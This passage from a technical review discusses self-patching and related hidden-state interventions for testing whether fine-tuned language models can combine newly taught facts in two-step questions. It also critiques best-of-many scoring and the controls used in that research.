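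Having the model describe the picture and reason in words before answering helped more in some cases. It raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37% and Pixtral-12B from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% its text model reached with a similar prompt. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers.

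## How does self-patching work, and what did it find about newly taught facts?

Dai and colleagues developed self-patching to study facts a model learns through fine-tuning (further training after the original training). A fine-tuned model can often state a new fact but fail a question that depends on it. For example, it may learn that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, yet be unable to name a drug that targets something expressed in embryos. Self-patching moves the hidden states for "embryo" to other layers and checks whether the answer becomes correct.

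### Reciting a fact without using it

The facts come from two public databases, a biomedical one covering diseases, genes and drugs, and an academic one covering authors, papers and fields of study. Dai and colleagues used six Qwen2.5 and LLaMA models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, these models answered only 3.8% to 4.9% of a sample of the biomedical facts and 5.0% to 6.0% of the academic ones, so nearly all of the facts were new to them.

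The researchers taught the models each fact as a short question with its answer, then tested them on questions that combined several facts:

| Task | Facts taught | Question tested | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | Embryo expresses IGFBP3; mecasermin targets IGFBP3 | Which drug targets a gene or protein expressed in embryo? | Mecasermin |
| Intersection | ALB carries acitretin; ALB carries propiolactone; acitretin can cause tinnitus | Which gene or protein carries both drugs? | ALB |

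In the chaining example, the bridge entity is IGFBP3. Intersection is easier because the answer is the same as in the single-fact questions, so a model that recites either fact about ALB answers correctly without comparing the two drugs. The fact about tinnitus is a distractor.

Dai and colleagues measure the difference between reciting and using a fact in two ways:

accuracy gap = accuracy on single facts − accuracy on combined questions

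time lag = epoch at which the combined question is mastered − epoch at which the facts are memorized

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and mastery means that the answer stays correct for several epochs in a row. In an earlier version of the paper, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model memorized the facts for chaining after 7.2 epochs on average and could use them after 11.8, a lag of 4.6 epochs. For intersection, the average lag was 1.1 epochs. These averages leave out the facts that the model never learned to use.

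After learning 1,000 biomedical facts, Qwen2.5-3B recited 99.7% of them but answered only 11.4% of the chaining questions. Larger models did slightly better, and teaching more facts at once tended to widen this gap. Teaching each fact in a separate run didn't remove it. Even when these runs updated all of the model's weights, chaining accuracy was at most 61%.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Real embryos express thousands of genes, so a model could name a drug that targets one of them and still be marked wrong. But this scoring problem can't explain similar failures with invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about fictional people, such as who someone's spouse was and where that spouse was born. The models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out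 their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance on new combinations, even though the training data included 450 worked examples of such combinations.

The models did better when only one of the two facts was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B the favorite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who had created a given person's favorite language. Across 17 datasets of this kind, the model answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly without writing out its reasoning, compared with about 65% of the questions about the second fact alone. Dai and colleagues' chaining questions use two newly taught facts, which is the harder case.

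### The procedure

Self-patching extends back-patching, which moves the state at one token to an earlier layer. It moves the states of a whole name, and in either direction. For the embryo question, the procedure is:

1. Find the tokens of the head entity, the one that the question starts from. Here that is "embryo".
2. Run the question and save the hidden states at those tokens after a source layer.
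3. Run the question again up to a target layer, and overwrite the states at the same tokens with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue from there and produce an answer.
5. Score the answer, either as right or wrong or by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on).
6. Repeat for every pair of source and target layers.

In the notation for patches, step 3 is

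h(P, i, l′) ← h(P, i, l) for every token i of the entity

Moving states to an earlier layer repeats some of the processing, as in back-patching, while moving them to a later layer skips some. For example, if the source is layer 3 and the target is layer 14, the saved states skip layers 4 to 14. The patch can affect other tokens only in the layers after the target, because up to that point those tokens have already received information from the original states.

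The scores form a grid called a layer-pair map. This is an invented example for one question and a model with six layers, where 1 means a correct answer:

| Source layer | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Target 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
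| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the source and target layers are the same. Writing a state back to its own layer changes nothing, so every diagonal cell shows the unpatched model's score. The 1s below the diagonal come from moving states to earlier layers, and those above it from moving states to later ones. In this example, the unpatched model gets the question wrong, but it answers correctly when states from layers 1, 2, 5 or 6 replace those at layer 3.

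The last column is also fixed in advance because, as in causal tracing, a state written into the last layer can affect the output only at the last token.

Self-patching takes its states from the failed run, so unlike causal tracing, it doesn't need a run in which the model answers correctly. The researcher needs to know the right answer only to score the result.

Dai and colleagues also used a cross-prompt version, which takes the states at "embryo" from the training question about which gene or protein embryos express and writes them into the chaining question. Here the diagonal no longer shows the unpatched model, because even a same-layer patch brings in a state from a different text. The cross-prompt maps resembled the ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.80 between the layer pairs that worked.

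This version helps narrow down what the moved states contain. In the chaining question, "embryo" comes at the end, so its states can draw on all the words before it, including "drug" and "targets", and could in principle already contain mecasermin. Nothing in the training question indicates that a drug is wanted, so its states can identify the embryo or the gene but can't have been prepared for the second step.

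A full map covers every pair of layers. A model with L layers has L² pairs, or 784 for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. The 28 pairs on the diagonal all give the same result, which leaves 756 patched runs per question. To follow learning over time, Dai and colleagues scanned 100 chaining questions after each of 30 epochs, which takes about 2.3 million patched runs for a 28-layer model. A typical experiment took between five hours and a day on eight GPUs.

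### How the map changes during training

Before a model has memorized the facts, moving its hidden states rarely helps. Dai and colleagues found that cells off the diagonal begin to give correct answers at about the time the model memorizes the facts, although the unpatched model still fails the chaining question. With further training, the region of working cells grows toward the diagonal, a spread they call "permeation". It reaches the diagonal in only some runs.

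In some runs, the model learns to recite the facts but never becomes able to use them. The researchers' explanation is that once the model can recite the facts, its error on the training questions is close to zero, so the updates to its weights become too small to make the facts usable.

The diagonal shows the unpatched model's score, so it turns correct exactly when the model learns to answer the question, whatever the reason. This is therefore not separate evidence that permeation causes generalization. Cells next to the diagonal are also hard to interpret. Neighboring layers have similar states, so moving a state by one layer is a small change, which may be enough to correct a model that is already close to the right answer. The more informative result is that states from distant layers can correct the answer as soon as the model has memorized the facts.

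Zhang and colleagues saw a related change while training their small transformer. Accuracy on new two-step questions rose as the model became able to use a bridge entity's state taken from a different fact. The model could first use states from facts that had appeared in two-step training questions, and later states from facts that had not. Accuracy on the corresponding test questions improved in the same order. But their training data included two-step questions, while Dai and colleagues taught only single facts.

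### Results for six models

After fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues tried all layer pairs on each question and counted it as correct if the best pair gave the right answer. The table shows accuracy on 500 chaining questions from each field:

| Model | Biomedical facts recited | Biomedical chaining, unpatched | Biomedical chaining, best pair | Academic chaining, unpatched | Academic chaining, best pair |
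|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.998 | 0.078 | 0.440 | 0.046 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.997 | 0.114 | 0.542 | 0.052 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.504 | 0.068 | 0.310 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.994 | 0.102 | 0.316 | 0.082 | 0.182 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.993 | 0.126 | 0.404 | 0.064 | 0.240 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.986 | 0.182 | 0.458 | 0.072 | 0.222 |

Chaining accuracy rose by a factor of between 2.2 (LLaMA-3.2-1B on academic facts) and 6.2 (Qwen2.5-1.5B, also on academic facts). On intersection questions, where the models already did well, accuracy rose from 0.77–0.87 to 0.92–0.99 in the biomedical data and from 0.93–0.98 to at least 0.99 in the academic data.

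Dai and colleagues call these figures an upper bound because the best pair can differ from question to question. Best-of-many scoring also gives each question hundreds of chances to be answered correctly, so the gains need to be compared with those from control patches. Even so, patching left about half or more of the chaining questions unanswered in nearly every case, and at least 69% of those about academic facts.

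The layer pairs that corrected the most answers formed two groups. In the first, the source was a late layer and the target a middle layer. This resembles back-patching, and would help if the useful information appears too late. In the second, the source was an early layer and the target was again a middle layer. The model answered correctly even though the entity's states had skipped several layers, so information appearing too late can't be the whole explanation. Writing states into late layers didn't help, which fits the evidence from Geva and colleagues that the model has already moved the information to the end of the prompt by then.

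Dai and colleagues infer from the two groups that the fact is already present in both early and late layers. The evidence for the early layers is weaker, because an early state might contain only the name "embryo", with the layers after the target adding the rest, or the patch might help by removing something the skipped layers had added. Dai and colleagues also applied a Patchscope to the entity in the training question, using a target prompt that listed diseases and their genes, such as cystic fibrosis and CFTR. It could decode the new facts from lower layers in LLaMA models than in Qwen models. As with any Patchscope, though, the layers after the patch could have supplied the gene.

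### The misalignment hypothesis

Dai and colleagues attribute these results to what they call knowledge–circuit misalignment. In their account, fine-tuning first puts a new fact wherever it most easily reduces the training error, often in very early or very late layers. The model can then recite the fact, but combining it with another fact happens in the middle layers, which the new information doesn't reach in a usable form.

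If the hypothesis is right, some hidden states should contain the new information after memorization even though the model doesn't use it, and moving those states to the right layers should immediately improve the answers. The self-patching results are consistent with both predictions. But they concern hidden states, so they can't show that early or late layers hold the fact in their weights.

A similar idea had appeared in research on knowledge editing. *CaKE* (2025) argues that models fail to use edited facts in multi-step questions because the edits don't match the way the models reason. Self-patching adds a way to look for this mismatch in individual facts and track it during training.

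An experiment by Balesni and colleagues is harder to explain by layer order alone. They trained Llama 3 8B on the first fact of each pair while updating only roughly the first 12 of its 32 layers, and on the second fact while updating only the next 12. The model should then have been able to find the bridge entity before reaching the layers that held the second fact, but it still couldn't combine the two facts. They also point out that if facts were stored in random layers and order were the only obstacle, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be around 50% without any intervention.

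The test has a weakness, because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the single facts. Dai and colleagues' hypothesis also concerns whether the information reaches the middle layers in a usable state, and putting the weights in the right order doesn't guarantee that it will. Balesni and colleagues suggest why it might not. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but it needs Hay as an input to find Hay's birthplace. A state that is good for producing a name may be poor for looking up facts about that person.

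The wording of a question can also cause a failure, even when the question needs only one fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught Pythia-410M the capitals of fictional countries using sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never completed the list entry "- Capital of X:" correctly. Training for four times as long didn't help. A second model had first seen other countries' capitals in five formats, none of them the list entry. After the same training on the new facts, it completed 97.7% of the list entries correctly.

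Jang and colleagues then patched the first model. When they copied the state just before the answer from the sentence into the list entry, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. In this case, the state at the name already held the information the model needed, and the problem was at the end of the prompt.

Dai and colleagues' chaining questions differ from their training questions in wording as well as in the number of steps, so unfamiliar wording may explain part of the gap they measured. It probably doesn't explain most of the errors that self-patching corrected, because changing the states at the entity's name fixed those errors but didn't help with the failures that Jang and colleagues studied. The comparison is loose, because Jang and colleagues used a much smaller model and one-step questions.

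### Training the middle layers to match the late ones

If the useful state is in a late layer and the model needs it in a middle one, training could bring the two closer together. Dai and colleagues' method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), adds a second term to the usual training loss:

L = L_LM + λ D(h(E, l_mid), sg[h(E, l_late)])

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the text of the new facts. h(E, l_mid) and h(E, l_late) are the states at the tokens of the head entity E in a middle and a late layer, D measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the weight of this term. The function sg ("stop gradient") makes the late state a fixed target, so the term pulls the middle state toward the late one. In the released settings, the middle layer is halfway through the model and the late layer is three-quarters of the way through, which are layers 14 and 21 in a 28-layer model.

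The layer pair is the same for every fact, and the model needs no patching when it answers questions. LRSD also keeps providing a training signal after the model has memorized the facts and the ordinary loss is close to zero. Consistent with this, chaining accuracy kept improving with LRSD after it had leveled off with ordinary fine-tuning.

On Qwen2.5-3B, LRSD raised chaining accuracy from 0.096 to 0.187, and the model still recited the facts as well as before. Chaining improved in all four models tested, and the LRSD run did better in all 12 pairs of runs that shared a random seed, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. It is small, however, compared with the 0.542 that Qwen2.5-3B reached with the best layer pair for each question.

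An independent test had worse results. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, used LRSD to change facts that models already knew, for example by making someone a citizen of Japan. The test questions asked for a further fact about the new object, such as the head of state of that person's country. Only the first fact was new, and the model already knew the second. Shi compared LRSD with plain fine-tuning and with a new method, LEGIBLE, on 213 such questions:

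| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| LRSD | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Unedited model, original facts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

LRSD did worse than plain fine-tuning in all three models. It also damaged other knowledge. Llama-3-8B kept only 7% of the unrelated facts it had known, compared with 65% after plain fine-tuning. With so much damage, we can conclude little about the misalignment hypothesis from the low score on two-step questions. Shi used the released settings but trained the model on one changed fact at a time for 40 epochs, whereas Dai and colleagues taught many new facts together. The settings may be too strong for single edits. The damage to Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B was smaller, though still considerable, and LRSD gave no benefit there either.

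Shi's explanation, which is close to the one suggested by Balesni and colleagues, is that fine-tuning teaches the model to say "Japan", but the second step needs a state like the one the model has when it reads about Japan. To test this, Shi copied the state at "Japan" in a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", into the two-step question at the end of the phrase that refers to the country. In fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on one form of the questions to about 0.55, from a range of 0.21 to 0.28. States for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20. The fine-tuned model could evidently still carry out the second step in many cases once it had a suitable state for the bridge entity.

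LEGIBLE trains the model to produce such a state by itself. Like LRSD, it pulls a hidden state toward a target, but the target is the original model's state for the new entity in the neutral sentence:

L_read = ‖h(d, l) − e(l)‖² / ‖e(l)‖²

Here d is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", h(d, l) is the state at its last token after layer l, and e(l) is the state for "Japan" at the same layer. A second term keeps the states for other people's countries from changing.

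Shi then changed only the target, keeping the layer and all other settings the same. When the target was the vector that makes the model output the new entity's name, accuracy was 0.22 to 0.23 in the three models, lower than with plain fine-tuning. The target therefore needs the right form as well as the right layer. This could explain why LRSD failed in Shi's tests, since late states tend to be closer to the model's output. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, however, the new facts had no older version to compete with, and late states did correct many answers when moved into the middle layers. The form of the state may matter less for such facts, or the later layers may use some late states despite their form.

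## Do gains from moved hidden states prove that the fact was stored there?

If moving a hidden state corrects the model's answer, the missing knowledge seems to have been in that state. Dai and colleagues argue that self-patching adds no new information, because it only moves states the model has already computed. If moving the states at "embryo" makes the model name mecasermin, they conclude that the model originally failed because it had the knowledge in the wrong place.

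Even without patching, there is good evidence that the knowledge is somewhere in the model. The fine-tuned models recite almost all the single facts. When Dai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to write out two reasoning steps, it answered 39.0% of the chaining questions correctly with one attempt at each, compared with 12.4% when it answered directly. The smallest Qwen model improved much less, from 7.8% to 13.2%.

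Gains from moving a hidden state don't prove that the state contained the fact. The patched run also uses the rest of the prompt and every layer after the target layer, and the researchers count a success if any pair of source and target layers gives the right answer.

### Hundreds of tries per question

Best-of-many scoring counts a question as a success if any layer or layer pair tried gives the right answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it for extracting attributes and for correcting answers to two-step questions, Biran and colleagues used it for back-patching, and Dai and colleagues used it for self-patching.

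Suppose that each patch has a 0.1% chance of giving the right answer by luck, and that all the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Experiment | Model | Tries per question | Chance of at least one lucky success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute extraction, for each source layer | GPT-J | 28 | 2.8% |
| Back-patching | LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% |
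| Self-patching | Qwen2.5-3B | 1,296 | 73% |
| Two-step correction with a Patchscope | Vicuna 13B | 1,600 | 80% |
| Back-patching | LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 96% |

These percentages are illustrative and don't come from the papers. Real chances will differ between tasks, and 36 of the 1,296 pairs in self-patching only repeat the unpatched run. Still, 0.1% is plausible for the chaining questions. When the researchers taught 1,000 facts at once, 500 of the taught answers were also the final answers to chaining questions. A model that named one of these 500 at random would be right at least 0.2% of the time.

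The scoring also weakens the premise that nothing new enters the model. Picking the best of 1,296 pairs requires knowing the right answer, and the choice can carry up to log₂ 1,296 ≈ 10.3 bits of information, enough to single out one of 1,296 equally likely answers.

However, the tries are not independent. Neighboring layers have similar states, so neighboring pairs often succeed or fail together. If all 16 pairs in each four-by-four block gave the same result, the 1,296 pairs would amount to only 81 independent tries, and the chance of a lucky success would fall from 73% to 7.8%. Accuracy with the best pair is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers vary across pairs.

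The number of tries also makes models hard to compare. Back-patching at the end of the first step corrected more failed questions in LLaMA 3 70B than in LLaMA 3 8B, but the larger model had more than six times as many layer pairs to try. The number of tries can't fully explain these differences, because Pythia 6.9B did better than both with 496 pairs.

### A control with 36 tries

Dai and colleagues checked whether any disturbance would help by patching in the head entity's states from another, randomly chosen question. This improved accuracy much less than self-patching did:

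| Model | Chaining: unpatched | Unrelated state | Self-patching | Intersection: unpatched | Unrelated state | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.078 | 0.150 | 0.440 | 0.793 | 0.873 | 0.987 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.114 | 0.184 | 0.542 | 0.798 | 0.856 | 0.986 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.124 | 0.194 | 0.504 | 0.774 | 0.890 | 0.956 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.126 | 0.207 | 0.404 | 0.815 | 0.915 | 0.969 |

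But self-patching had more chances to succeed by luck than the control did. The unrelated state was inserted only into the layer it came from, so the control's score in Qwen2.5-3B was the best of 36 results, while self-patching's was the best of 1,296. If each try independently had a 0.1% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 3.5% of the time with 36 tries and 73% of the time with 1,296.

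The control tried fewer layer pairs than self-patching, which could explain much of the difference in their results. In Qwen2.5-3B, unrelated states corrected about 8% of the questions that the model had failed, and self-patching corrected 48%. If the control had tried every layer pair with the same success rate per try, it would have corrected about 94% if the tries were independent, or 52% if layers behaved in groups of four. Full independence is implausible because 94% is more than self-patching achieved, but 52% is close to the self-patching result. Both figures are extrapolations, and the true one could be much lower, since many layer pairs may never help. The control doesn't show how well unrelated states would do with as many tries as self-patching.

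On intersection questions, the control is already a problem for the claim that the fact was stored in the moved states. With far fewer tries than self-patching, unrelated states produced 31% to 65% of its improvement. On chaining questions, they produced 16% to 29%.

### Evidence that the gains aren't just luck

The success of a patch depends heavily on its position. Dai and colleagues took about 500 training runs in which Qwen2.5-7B memorized the facts behind one chaining question but never learned to answer it. Patching at the entity's name corrected 64.1% of these failures, compared with 13.6% at a random position, 19.9% at the words for either relation, and 40.3% at the end-of-sequence token. Dai and colleagues don't report how many layer pairs they tried at each position. If the number was the same, extra tries can't explain the higher rate at the name.

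Other differences could also contribute to the gap. A name often has several tokens, and self-patching overwrites all of them. The answer is also likely to depend more on the name than on a random word, so patching the name may produce more varied answers and therefore more chances of a correct one by luck. Counting the distinct answers at each position would show whether patching the name does produce more variety.

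Patching the token that marks the beginning of the text still corrected 4.9% of the failures. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so that token's state can't contain anything about the question, and these corrections must come from the disturbance that patching causes. In each of these runs, the model learned only the facts for one question, so when disturbed it had few newly learned answers to give, and the right one was among them.

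The pattern of successful layer pairs is further evidence that the gains are not due to luck. The ordinary map and the map made with states from the training question have a correlation of 0.80, which random successes would not produce. But both maps use the same target prompt, and late target layers never help in either, which alone produces some correlation. A third map, made with states from unrelated questions, would show how much of the pattern depends on the target prompt alone.

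The timing supports the same conclusion, since patching rarely helps before the model has memorized the facts. At the epoch of memorization, at least one pair restored the answer in 73% of the LLaMA-3.1-8B runs that later generalized and in 63% of the Qwen2.5-7B runs, while the unpatched models succeeded in 12% and 5%. The gains therefore depend on training, but they could come partly from a tendency to output "mecasermin" that the model also acquires when it memorizes the facts.

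LRSD uses no patches at test time, so there is no need to choose one for each question. Dai and colleagues picked LRSD's layer pair in a pilot with Qwen2.5-3B, then used the same relative depths in three other models. Chaining accuracy rose in those models too, from 0.085 to 0.166 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only from 0.089 to 0.106 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Best-of-many scoring can't explain these gains, but they come from changing the weights, so they don't show what the original hidden states contained.

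The combined evidence makes it unlikely that luck explains all the gains, but it doesn't show how much smaller the self-patching gains would be with a fair control.

### Restoring an answer with the wrong fact

Even a reliable gain may come from something other than the fact. In their experiment with fictional capitals, Jang and colleagues got Pythia-410M to complete the list entry "- Capital of X:" by copying in a state from a sentence about the same capital. They then repeated the patch with states from other texts:

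| Text that supplied the state | After layer 2 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the right capital | 96.3% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Sentence about another country's capital | 95.8% | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| Sentence about a currency | 96.1% | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| Sentence about a population | 95.9% | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| "The weather today is" | 89.5% | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| None (random vector of the same length) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

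States from the wrong fact worked almost as well as states from the right one. The wrong-fact states can't have supplied the capital, so the model must have obtained it from the rest of the run, which still included the country's name. The patch apparently cued the model to produce the answer in a way it had learned. Part of this cue is the final word, since rewriting the list entry to end in "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy to 94.8% without any patch.

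The sentence about the weather mentions no country, but its hidden state still worked well in the earliest layers. In Pythia-410M, it had almost no effect by layer 6, while states from sentences about other countries or relations still worked. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weather sentence's hidden state raised accuracy from 60.3% to at least 98.9% at every layer tested.

Jang and colleagues also reduced the cue to a single direction. They subtracted the state at the end of "The value of X:" from the state at the end of "The value of X is" and added the difference to the failing list entry. Accuracy rose from 0% to 92.1%, although neither phrase mentions a capital.

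If the experiment had tested only the right fact's state and a random vector, the result would have been 96.3% against 0%, which would look like proof that the moved state contained the capital. Only the comparison with states from other facts shows that this conclusion is wrong.

This result doesn't transfer directly to self-patching. Jang and colleagues patched the end of the prompt, which left the country's name in place, whereas self-patching overwrites the name. If a researcher replaces the states at "embryo" with those of another body part, the model may lose the information about which body part the question concerns. A wrong-fact state could therefore fail because it contains the wrong name, even if the right state contains only the right name.

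A more informative control would keep the name and remove the new fact. Before fine-tuning, the model's states at "embryo" identify the embryo but can't contain the new fact, because the model hasn't learned it yet. Copying these states into the fine-tuned model would test whether the moved state needs to contain the new fact or only the name. Dynamic weight grafting already shows that old and new weights can work together in a single run.

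### What an early state removes

Copying an early state into a middle layer raises a further problem, which follows from the formula for the residual stream. If the source is layer 3 and the target is layer 14, the state that the patch overwrites is

h(i, 14) = h(i, 3) + [a(i, 4) + m(i, 4)] + … + [a(i, 14) + m(i, 14)]

Replacing h(i, 14) with h(i, 3) only removes what layers 4 to 14 added at that token. Anything useful in h(i, 3) was already part of the sum h(i, 14), unless a layer in between had cancelled it. Any improvement must therefore come from removing the later contributions.

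That could help in different ways. The skipped layers may have added older associations with embryos that competed with the new gene. Or the early state may have contained a weak signal that became clearer once the other contributions were gone, because each layer rescales its input. In the second case, the early state held something useful, though not necessarily the new fact.

Removal is a less natural explanation when the source is a late layer, because patching from a late layer brings later contributions to an earlier point. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the gains came from late source layers.

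Dai and colleagues ran pilot experiments to choose a layer pair for LRSD. In Qwen2.5-3B, plain fine-tuning gave a chaining accuracy of 0.102. Pulling the state at layer 11 toward the one at layer 18 raised it to 0.153, as the misalignment hypothesis predicts. But pulling layer 18 toward layer 11 worked just as well, at 0.159. This reverse pull can't help by bringing late information to an earlier layer, but it may help by making the layers in between add less.

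After the main LRSD runs, the two chosen layers had nearly identical states at the entity's name. Their squared distance fell from 34–71% of the late state's squared length to about 0.1%, so the layers between them made almost no net contribution. But removing contributions can also do harm. When the researchers pulled layer 18 toward layer 9, the model could recite only 26% of the single facts. The result for the reversed pair also comes from one small model. The pair they finally chose pulls a middle layer toward a late one and scored 0.187, better than either direction.

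### Controls that would separate these explanations

The simplest correction is to choose the layer pair in advance. A researcher could find the best pair on half of the questions and use only that pair on the other half, so that each test question gets a single try.

An earlier version of the self-patching paper reports something close to this, with two fixed layer pairs for each model. Average chaining accuracy was 0.357, compared with 0.121 without patching and 0.444 with the best pair for each question. Such a gain is very unlikely to come from luck in only two tries. But the researchers derived the fixed pairs from results on the same kind of questions, and the reported figures are strikingly regular, with the fixed pairs recovering 75% of the best-pair gain in all three Qwen models and 70% in all three LLaMA models. The current version no longer includes the table with these results,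 so a new test on held-out questions would be better evidence.

Researchers should test states for a wrong fact as many times as states for the right one. For Qwen2.5-3B, this means copying the states of another entity with the same number of tokens between all 1,296 layer pairs. They should also check which wrong answers appear. If the states for "liver" make the model name a drug for a gene expressed in the liver, the patched state is influencing the second step. If the model instead answers "mecasermin" about as often as it does with the states for "embryo", the original gain depended little on information about the embryo.

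*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) is a useful example to follow on random states. In it, LLaMA 3.1 8B answered arithmetic word problems in two ways, with written reasoning and with instructions to give only the final number. Mehrafarin and colleagues then copied single states from the written reasoning to the end of the second prompt. The model solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered directly and 84.6% with written reasoning, but at least one patch gave the right answer for 99.5%.

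To test whether the content of the states mattered, they took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and turned each state h partly or fully in a random direction:

h̃ = ‖h‖ (α h/‖h‖ + √(1 − α²) u)

The vector u has length 1 and is at right angles to h, so the new state always has the original length. At α = 1 the state is unchanged, and at α = 0 its direction is entirely random.

| α | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
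|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still gave the right answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

The steady decline shows that the direction of the state matters. But Mehrafarin and colleagues report the 20.7% as a success rate per patch, while the 99.5% counts a problem as solved if any patch works. Ten independent patches, each with a 20.7% chance of success, would give at least one right answer 90% of the time. Random states might therefore also do very well if one successful patch were enough.

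The random patches may have worked by disrupting the instruction to give only a number. After ordinary patches, the model often wrote out its reasoning, and these full solutions were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for answers without reasoning. In such cases, the patch may have supplied a way of answering, as in the capitals experiment, while the model solved the problem from the text of the prompt.

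Mehrafarin and colleagues also show how the score depends on the number of patches tried. When the model could generate a long answer, the best single combination of layer and relative position in the first quarter of the reasoning solved 71% to 80% of the problems. In later quarters, the best combination solved at most 24%. The researchers chose these combinations using the same problems, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. But plotting the score against the number of patches distinguishes a patch that works in general from a collection of patches that each work on a few problems.

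A random state is a weak control, as the 0% in the capitals experiment shows. For self-patching, the most direct test is still to compare states from before and after fine-tuning, using the same fixed layer pair. If both make the model name mecasermin equally often, the moved state didn't need to contain the new fact. If only the state from after fine-tuning works, training must have added something useful to it, but that could be a better cue for the later layers rather than the gene itself. Replacing IGFBP3 with another gene inside the state, and checking whether the answer changes to a drug for that gene, would help distinguish these two possibilities.
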